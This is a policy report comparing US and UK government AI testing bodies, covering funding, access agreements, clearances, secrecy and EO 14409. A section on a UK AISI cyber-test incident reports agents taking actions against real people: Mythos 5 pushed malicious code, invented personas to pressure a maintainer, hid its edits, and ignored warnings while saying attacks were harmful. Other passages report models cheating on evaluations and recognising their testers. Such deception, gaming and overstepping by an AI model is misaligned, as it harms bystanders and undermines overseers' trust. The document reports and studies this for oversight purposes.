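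The center's access to models grew in the same period. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already updated theirs, so the center now had agreements with five developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the center versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

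Forty evaluations is a lot for a body that had just over 20 staff in late 2025. But the figure includes evaluations done both before and after a model's release, and outsiders cannot tell how thorough most of them were.

Meanwhile, the center lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took the post in April and held it for four days. Chris Fall replaced him, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after about three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has also run the center since then.

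Fall may never have been fully in charge of the center. In about April, the month Burns was dismissed, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it jointly, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Nothing public connects this arrangement with Fall's departure, but a good scientist considering the job would want to know about it.

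The center changed its name again in the autumn, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The renaming had more to do with that order than with the center's work.

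### Closer to the White House

CAISI's reporting lines matter much more than its name. On October 12, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. This may be the informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November.

A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. IFP's account of the spring gives some support to this. When Anthropic released Mythos to selected users, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later. Even an accurate assessment is of little use if it doesn't reach the people who need it, and a White House official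 can get it to them faster than a laboratory manager at NIST can.

Critics worry that the White House might alter the center's assessments. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that people had hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in institutions like the center. No evidence has emerged that the White House has altered a finding, but the center no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

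Supporters have so far been right about the center's prominence but wrong about its funding, which was still $10 million a year in November. The administration asked Congress for more in its fiscal 2027 budget, but it prepared that request before the alarm over Mythos.

The informality is the worst part of the arrangement. If a statute or published order had placed CAISI under the White House, Congress could ask the responsible official what the testers had found and who had seen it first. The informal line gives the White House much of the same influence but leaves Commerce to answer Congress's questions. CAISI also lacks the incentive to be neutral that Bimber saw in OTA, because it answers to one president instead of two parties.

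### How Britain hired its testers

The British government began in 2023 with a taskforce, which later became an institute, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth and given about £100 million. It recruited quickly. By February 2024 it had hired leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and 23 more researchers since October. By May it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. According to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026), it had over 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026 and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

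Salaries probably don't explain Britain's lead. UK AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which at recent exchange rates is close to the $195,200 ceiling for ordinary US federal technical posts. But the British institute had money for many more posts, and its early hires made it attractive to others. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had done well-known safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The American center lost a series of directors, and NIST's offices were "crumbling", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

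UK AISI is a research body with no regulatory powers. In July 2025 a minister described its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*).

The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before its US counterpart changed its name. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. The government said at the time that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

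The institute's work later changed to a limited extent, but critics who feared in 2025 that it would drop everything except crime and terrorism were mostly wrong. It has published on AI-generated abuse material and on how to test whether models help with fraud. But it has also studied whether chatbots mislead voters, whether models flatter their users and whether AI makes office workers more productive, which are not security questions in the ordinary sense. A fund it runs with partners had raised £27 million by February 2026 for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

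### A department disappears

British ministers have changed the institute's place in government more than its work. On July 22, 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other departments. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. In October the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

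The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake, mainly because three departments would now have to coordinate what one had done. Two industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had written to Burnham beforehand, arguing among other things that it would slow the AI testing institute's work (Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*). AI developers' trade associations do not usually defend the body that examines their members' products. They may value the testing institute's expertise or find it comfortable to deal with.

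There is no sign yet that the move has hurt the institute, which published more than half a dozen pieces of work in the following three months. But OTA's staff also worked productively until it closed. UK AISI has a bigger budget and more supporters than CAISI, but hardly any more legal protection. A prime minister who wanted to merge it with the Cabinet Office's new AI taskforce, whose job is partly to promote growth, could probably do so just by announcing it in another fact sheet.

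The institute has also been close to the head of government for some time. In December 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is a closer personal tie than anything the Associated Press described in Washington, and it caused much less alarm. I suspect

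 that publication explains the difference, because readers can check the British institute's results for signs of political editing.

### A test that attacked strangers

In late July 2026 UK AISI had the worst accident it has disclosed, and its response shows how frank an in-house body can be about its own mistakes. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models. Each AI agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers let the agents use the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as they normally did. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

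In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The unsanctioned behaviour began on July 25. The institute's security staff noticed it on July 28, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

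The institute published its account a week later, describing its errors more quickly and in more detail than most government bodies do. It admitted that testers had set up some runs wrongly, so that the task looked impossible to complete within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from outsiders, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. On the risk of open internet access, it wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to clean up and notify the users the agent had contacted.

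The institute had some warning. In April it had reported that an agent confined to one of its test environments identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. On July 21, four days before the trouble began, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. These results were good reasons to watch the agents more closely, even though they didn't predict an attack on strangers.

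The October investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), deals almost entirely with the model. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that such an attack would harm a real person. Five of the six other Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

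This adds very little to the August report's account of the institute's failures. Järviniemi and colleagues mention the need for safer test environments but refer readers elsewhere for the details. Their work is, however, good evidence of the institute's independence from developers. Anthropic's researchers had worked closely with the institute on the transcripts, and the institute still concluded that Mythos 5 made up invalid excuses more often than any other model it tested. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

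The institute is giving the transcripts to METR for an outside review. METR knows the subject as well as anyone, but it relies on access from Anthropic, one of the two organisations whose conduct it will review. A reviewer with no tie to either organisation would be more convincing, if one with the necessary skills exists.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

In November 2026, the Associated Press put the American center's budget at $10 million a year, while IFP estimated about $15 million for fiscal 2026. IFP counted the same $10 million from Congress plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the center could spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP's estimate was reasonable when it was made, but fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so $10 million is the better figure for the period since, unless the center has found other money.

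Even $15 million is small beside the British budget, which is about $80 million if the Associated Press's comparison is right. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That comparison is a little unfair, because a larger country does not need a larger team to test the same models, and testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, costs about the same in either country.

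### Access by invitation

The two bodies get access to unreleased models through agreements that are all voluntary. The British ones include memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and a collaboration with Microsoft from May 2026. A minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was "very well respected by developers" and that this was why it had early access (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister meant this as praise, but if access depends on developers' respect, the institute's staff have a reason to avoid whatever would lose it.

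American safety officials crash-test cars and publish the results. They buy the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot keep a bad car out of the test. AI testers can also buy access to a model once it is on sale, but they cannot buy access to an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed.

The published record does not suggest that UK AISI has become lenient towards AI companies. In February 2026 it described an automated attack that breaks the best-defended AI systems. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A body captured by the industry would be unlikely to have published either finding. However, outsiders cannot see any work that went unpublished or any wording that researchers softened in drafts.

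In September, the month after the incident report, Anthropic refused to submit Mythos 5.1 before release. The timing may be a coincidence. The refusal was also less complete than it first appeared, because Järviniemi and colleagues included the model in their October study with its cyber filters off and its full reasoning visible, which ordinary customers do not get. The institute evidently lost early access to the model but kept unusual access later. Later access is nearly as good for explaining how a model behaves, but it is useless for warning ministers before a launch.

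Access also gives the institute no power to stop a release. In another debate on Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's model, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She is right that testing failed to protect the victims, but her complaint applies more to the law than to the testing, because even a perfect test would have produced only advice, which xAI could have ignored.

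A further weakness of the American agreements is that the government can also rewrite them. NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and Trump's AI plan. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may want competent testers, and may also prefer a voluntary federal test to binding state laws. Whatever the motive, a tester whose budget grows because a developer lobbied for it has a potential conflict of interest when assessing that developer.

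### People who change sides

Both bodies hire from the companies they test and lose people to them. Irving and Leung worked at OpenAI before joining the British institute, as did Paul Christiano before leading safety work at the American one. Kelly joined Anthropic after directing the American institute, and Tomek Korbak, who worked on ways to control untrustworthy AI agents at the British institute, moved to OpenAI.

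These moves do not show that anyone's work was biased. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a company that builds them, and a government that refused to hire them would have very few testers. The main danger is that the job a tester wants next will influence their assessments. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years may hesitate over a harsh sentence about Claude, or may write it more carefully to impress people there. American law bars some former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but it does not stop them from taking a job at a company they assessed.

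A sponsor could easily reduce the problem by keeping staff off tests of a recent employer's models and requiring them to report any discussions with developers about jobs. A long ban on working for AI companies after they leave would probably do more harm than good, because researchers who already accept a large pay cut to join the government would also be giving up their next job.

### What more money would buy

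IFP has estimated the cost of two larger versions of the American center. The more limited version would cost $26 million a year. It would run basic tests of new American and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and write baseline standards. The administration has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, which would pay for roughly this version.

The full version would cost $84 million, close to what Britain spends. It would test more models, more often and for more dangers, and would help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects. It would help set up a center through which banks, utilities and other companies could warn each other of AI-enabled attacks. Building tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, monitoring the field and running the tests $13.7 million, sharing results and working on international standards $10.2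 million, and bringing AI researchers into government $3.5 million. The remaining $32 million or so would cover support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

Two of IFP's assumptions look too optimistic. It expects tests to run for many years before they need major changes. UK AISI's experience suggests a much shorter life, at least for cyber tests, since the length of task that models can finish has been doubling every few months. IFP also sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million a year. UK AISI's tests with different computing caps suggest that a center that economised on computing would tend to underestimate the danger. Developers could donate computing, as they sometimes do for METR, but that would make the center more dependent on them.

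The Federation of American Scientists' plan, CAISI+, would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. It would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff and a small computing cluster, disconnected from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by hostile states. The cluster accounts for much of the difference from IFP's plan. The center could use it to hold a copy of a developer's model and examine its internal workings, or to test the model on secret nuclear weapons data. The federation argues that hosting a model without such a cluster would carry an unacceptable risk of theft.

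Under this plan, the center's director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing and to call urgent meetings of senior security officials. This would bring the center at least as close to the White House as the arrangement critics now fear, but the relationship would be public and set out in law. The plan adds some protection through a five-year authorisation, annual reports to Congress, a GAO review after three years and a separate National Academies study of the center's science.

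Some of the suggested funding sources carry risks. Both groups mention a NIST foundation, a charity through which companies and philanthropists could support the center's work. IFP suggests using it for things like fellowships, and says Congress should still pay for the core work. But the foundation could let AI developers help fund their own assessor, and RAND's experience shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a donor influenced the advice. IFP's list of stopgaps includes a safer idea, which is to let other federal agencies buy evaluations from the center. RAND was able to resist pressure from the Air Force because it had a second customer in the Pentagon. The center would gain less, since all its customers would answer to the same president, but an energy or homeland security department that had paid for a result would at least notice if it never arrived.

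Even with $155 million a year, the center would have no right to see unreleased models until Congress acts. It would still have to ask developers for them, and developers could refuse. The federation recommends only that the White House study whether existing emergency powers are enough and report to Congress on what new laws might be needed.

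## Who gets access to secrets, and who may publish what they find?

For some tests, an assessor needs knowledge that only governments hold, as well as access to an unreleased model. Some results would help an attacker if the assessor published them. American law has different rules for each kind of secret, and an assessor with easy access to one kind may have no access to another.

### Three kinds of secret

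The government's secrets include how nuclear weapons work and what hostile states and terrorists are trying to build. A tester who doesn't know how a bomb is designed can't always tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently. OpenAI used only unclassified information to test the nuclear knowledge of deep research, its AI agent that writes research reports. In its February 2025 safety report on the agent, the company wrote that a comprehensive assessment would require help from the Energy Department.

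Nuclear weapons design is also legally unusual because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from public sources. In 1979 the US government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist without a security clearance had pieced together. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A chatbot could piece together a design in much the same way, and a tester who got it to do so might not be allowed to show the result to a colleague.

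Developers' secrets include their safeguards, models without safeguards, and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model and remove its safeguards. Developers therefore usually let testers use a model remotely without giving them the weights. Remote access is enough for most tests of behaviour, but not for studying a model's internal workings. The Trade Secrets Act offers developers some reassurance, because a federal employee who leaks a company's secrets can be fired and imprisoned.

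An assessor can also create a secret by discovering something, such as a prompt that defeats a model's biology filter. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that is owned by, controlled by or produced for the government. If METR found such a prompt in its own research, it could therefore publish it, as long as its agreement with the developer allowed that. If METR found the same prompt under a federal contract, the government could classify it, so an assessor may give up the right to publish by accepting the contract.

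### Clearances and secure rooms

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". With rare exceptions, applicants for a clearance must be US citizens. An agency or an employer that already does classified work has to sponsor them. They fill in a long questionnaire on subjects including foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance. Top Secret cases took roughly eight months on average in early 2025. The Energy Department has its own equivalent, the Q clearance, for nuclear weapons secrets.

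Whoever holds secret information decides separately whether someone with a clearance has a need to know it. A CAISSI employee with a Top Secret clearance is entitled to see the National Security Agency's AI tests only if the agency agrees that the job requires it.

People may discuss the most sensitive intelligence only in a room built to prevent eavesdropping. Testing an AI model there also requires an approved computer system that can run the model. The developer has to install a copy in the room or supply it through a cloud service approved for secrets. Building such a room and getting it approved can take a year or more, so an assessor that waits for a dangerous model to appear before starting may be too late.

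The organisation also needs a facility clearance, which again requires a sponsor and typically takes several months to a year. Its senior managers must hold clearances, and it must disclose foreign owners, loans and income. If the government sees a risk of foreign control, it can demand changes to the board or limits on what an investor may learn. This could be awkward for a small evaluator that relies on foreign donors, and for the many top AI firms that have foreign investors.

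Access to secrets also limits what an assessor may say later. People who see the most closely held intelligence make a lifelong promise to submit related writing for official review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained secrets.

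The government can also withdraw a clearance, and courts have rarely questioned its reasons since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who as head of CISA had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also ordered the suspension of clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. An AI evaluator that needed clearances for its largest contract could lose them in the same way after an unwelcome finding.

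FFRDCs have the easiest access to government secrets, since they already have cleared staff and secure buildings. JASON's members also have clearances. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, and UK AISI belongs to a government that can clear its staff. An ordinary contractor without defence work has the longest wait for clearance. But CAISI, UK AISI and METR's staff at Anthropic have seen far more of the developers' secrets than the FFRDCs have. A sponsor that needs access to both government and developer secrets will probably have to combine two assessors, or start clearing people well before it needs them.

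### What Executive Order 14409 does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a system for testing frontier models. The NSA collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The three agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the order does not mention the testing center at NIST.

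The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to test how well a model can carry out or support cyberattacks, then set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, this phrase seems to refer to the threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo on FFRDCs, it also covers the decision on each model, which is plausible because the order names no other official to make that decision. A senator who wrote to the White House that month thought the director also decides who may see the results. This is more doubtful, because the order requires the three agencies together to share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

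A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then spent a month with its partners, the government would have about two months before the public could use the model.

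Secret tests make it harder for developers to volunteer. A developer can't score its own model, so it must approach the government before it knows whether the scheme applies. A large company with government contacts can manage this, but a small one may not realise that its model is near the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that developers without clearances may not learn how their own model scored.

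The tests also cover only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing viruses would fall outside the scheme, although general-purpose models have tended to improve at both. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find every risk. The order provided no new money. Under it, federal computer systems would also hold sensitive details about models, which would attract spies and thieves.

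According to the order, its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence to release one. But that provision doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. It could legally have refused, but Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier gave it a strong reason to agree. In July *Axios* reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group much friendlier to the administration's technology policy, had reached a similar conclusion in June.

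### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The testing excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This gap is strange on security grounds, because a developer can't recall an open model after releasing it. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants American open models to spread around the world, and a month's wait would not help with that. The NSA wants access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official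 says* (2026), but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

The White House showed the rules to large developers but largely left out open-source developers. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours established companies. It probably does, since they can plan a model's safeguards and launch date around rules that smaller competitors have to guess.

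In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Within two weeks the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The administration later refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

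In mid-October nobody outside could say exactly which models the framework covered or who had a copy of it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If so, it would directly affect UK AISI. Anthropic had refused to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute a month earlier, though no public evidence connects that refusal with the American framework.

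### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on tested models while the government put the order into effect. The report, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and identified Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. Concern was growing at the time that models such as Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

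The halt was only partial at first. On July 8 CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Later that month, CAISI and the British institute released their joint assessment of Kimi K3. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

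The July reports make it hard to defend the halt as a way of keeping dangerous information from attackers. A report that names the best open-weight model for hacking helps criminals choose which one to download. A score for an unreleased American model would help them much less, because they can't get the model. The need to keep developers' trust explains the difference better. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the center confidential access that they could withdraw, and Z.ai had not. Politics could explain it too, since the administration had an obvious interest in reports showing that Chinese models were behind.

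Members of both parties objected. On June 26 the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. On August 4 five Democratic senators asked which standards the government used to restrict a model, whether outside experts could help with the benchmarks, and how a company could challenge a decision. Their letter, which Senator Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

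Nine days later Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Commerce to justify the halt. He also complained that the center's recent reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump had called for such tests in his AI plan. If he is right, officials were narrowing what the center told the public even about foreign models.

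### Arguments for and against secrecy

Publishing a working attack before anyone can fix the flaw would be reckless, and a few lines of laboratory advice could help a terrorist more than a full report of test scores. Publishing tests based on intelligence would also reveal what a government knows. Hickok, who opposes the secrecy of the scheme, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps tests useful for longer, because developers may train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident.

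Developers may also be more candid if they expect the government to keep findings confidential. They have given testers models with no safeguards, which they would be unlikely to do if every embarrassing result were published immediately. But this argument is easy to overstate, since UK AISI publishes unflattering findings about OpenAI and Anthropic and still gets unusual access, although Anthropic's refusal in September suggests there may be a limit.

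The main argument against secrecy is that testers make mistakes that outsiders could catch, such as leaving an unrealistic shortcut in a simulated network. When RAND published its reassuring study of biological attacks, outsiders could criticise the study's design and check its arithmetic. Only a small group can do that for the NSA's benchmarks, and everyone in it works for, or has made promises to, the same government.

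Secrecy can also hide a decision to overrule the testers. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though, according to Anthropic, the department's own testers had praised the model's safeguards. If so, officials may have had good reasons to overrule them, such as intelligence about an attacker. But the public and any future officials who want to learn from the episode have only Anthropic's account.

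The American armed forces have long had this problem. In 1986 Congress put the Pentagon's independent testing office in charge of firing live weapons at new vehicles, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) recounts this history and reported in August that the Pentagon was ending the office's public reports. GAO had warned in June that new weapons might reach troops before the office could find their faults. AI agencies have less of a stake in a model than the Army had in the Bradley, because they don't build the models, but they use them and may have promised ministers that a model is safe.

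Hickok correctly objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. She also objects that it allows no information requests, but the order doesn't repeal the Freedom of Information Act, as the 132 pages show. GAO also has its own powers to audit agencies, though these achieve little if nobody requests audits. In 2008 GAO's head told senators that his office still had space at the NSA but didn't use it, because Congress wasn't requesting audits there.

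### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest case for secret testing. Anthropic has worked with the government on nuclear risk since April 2024, when specialists from NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. According to *Axios*, this was probably the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The specialists could compare Claude's answers with real weapons knowledge that Anthropic's staff could not lawfully see.

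Anthropic's "Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership" (August 2025) describes how, after about a year of tests, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation from one like a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. On several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use it made more false alarms, particularly when news from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons.

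The list let the specialists turn knowledge they could not share into a tool that others could use. NNSA controlled its distribution but did not classify it, so engineers without clearances could work with it and Anthropic could offer the method to other developers. A similar list might work for biology or cyberattacks, though the dangerous knowledge in those fields is much less concentrated in government laboratories.

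The public learned how well the filter worked on artificial prompts but not how much the unfiltered model knew. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a further problem in *Wired* in October 2025. If nobody had trained the model on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result might show only that it lacked the knowledge, and would be weak evidence that the testers' questions were thorough. A later model might do much worse.

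NNSA could answer Khlaaf without revealing a weapon design. It could say how many specialists took part, how long they worked, whether they tested the model without its safeguards, and whether it gave them anything they couldn't find in public sources. The number of testers was never much of a secret, but the last answer is sensitive because a "yes" would encourage people to seek the same information. NNSA could delay that answer until Anthropic had installed the filter.

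OpenAI's work with the laboratories has a different weakness, which is a conflict of interest. In January 2025 it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories to use. Most assessors struggle to bring a model together with people who know the secrets, and running it inside a secure site solves that problem. But the laboratories wanted the model mainly as a research tool. A laboratory that relies on a developer's model for its research is both a customer and a potential assessor, and it would be worse off if its own tests led to restrictions on the model.

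### Publishing part of a finding

Governments often publish a summary and keep the details in a classified annex. For an AI model, the summary could give the dangers tested, the hours spent, the testers' confidence and the general result, and the annex could contain the prompts and the intelligence behind them. But whoever writes the summary may make it sound more certain than the full assessment. In October 2002 the US government published a short version of its secret estimate of Iraq's weapons. The secret version recorded that the Energy Department, whose laboratories employ the government's centrifuge experts, doubted that Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The public version said only that "some" specialists disagreed. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised that omission in 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

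The testers should therefore write or approve the public summary, and it should identify who disagreed. OTA partly achieved this in 1988. The Pentagon had withheld three chapters on missile defence, but OTA printed their main conclusions, so readers at least knew that something was missing. JASON had less control over its plutonium summary, which NNSA first released with every finding blacked out.

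Withholding only the dangerous details of research is difficult because some people need them. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked two teams working on making bird flu spread between mammals to publish their work without the full methods. The government then could not find a practical way to give the methods only to people who needed them, such as vaccine researchers. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, and journals published both. AI assessors would face the same difficulty with a jailbreak that rival developers need to know about, so they should decide who will receive the details before they find one.

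Cleared reviewers from outside the agency can check what the public can't see. They need the raw logs, enough time to rerun some tests and permission to publish whether they agree with the finding, even if they can't give all their reasons. Assessment by FFRDCs would be one way to do this. The sponsor shouldn't be able to choose only reviewers it expects to agree. Critics fairly accused OTA of doing that when it chose referees for its paper on beam weapons.

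Legislators can receive the whole report in secret, and they have power over budgets that a scientific reviewer lacks. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee marks deleted passages in its public reports with asterisks, so readers can see where the cuts are. But the committee needs the prime minister's clearance to publish. In October 2019 it sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference. He did not clear it until after the December election. Parliament then took months to appoint a new committee, and the report appeared in July 2020.

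A fixed deadline would make such delays harder to arrange. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, usually gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since July 2025, it has also announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the company, naming the product but withholding the details. An AI assessor could likewise quickly disclose that it had tested a model and sent the developer a serious finding, which would make the finding much harder to suppress.

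Ninety days would suit a jailbreak, which a developer can usually block with a new filter. It would work less well for a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, because the developer can't add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded. The assessor might then have to withhold some details indefinitely, but it could still publish the overall result on time. An extension should require a written reason from a named official and have its own end date.

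## Which arrangement fits which task, and what should the contract say?

An assessor with the right to publish on a fixed date may still hesitate to use it if publishing would embarrass the sponsor that pays most of its salaries. No arrangement both removes that worry and gives the assessor quick access to the model. The ratings below are judgements based on a few cases, and a well-run contractor can easily do better than a badly run agency.

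| Arrangement | Independence | Resistance to capture | Continuity of expertise | Access to secrets | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Medium: has other clients but wants the next order | Low: may also sell to developers | Low: the team can scatter when the contract ends | Mixed: some know developers' models well, few hold clearances | High with a framework contract, low without one | Low: $250,000 for Gladstone's report |
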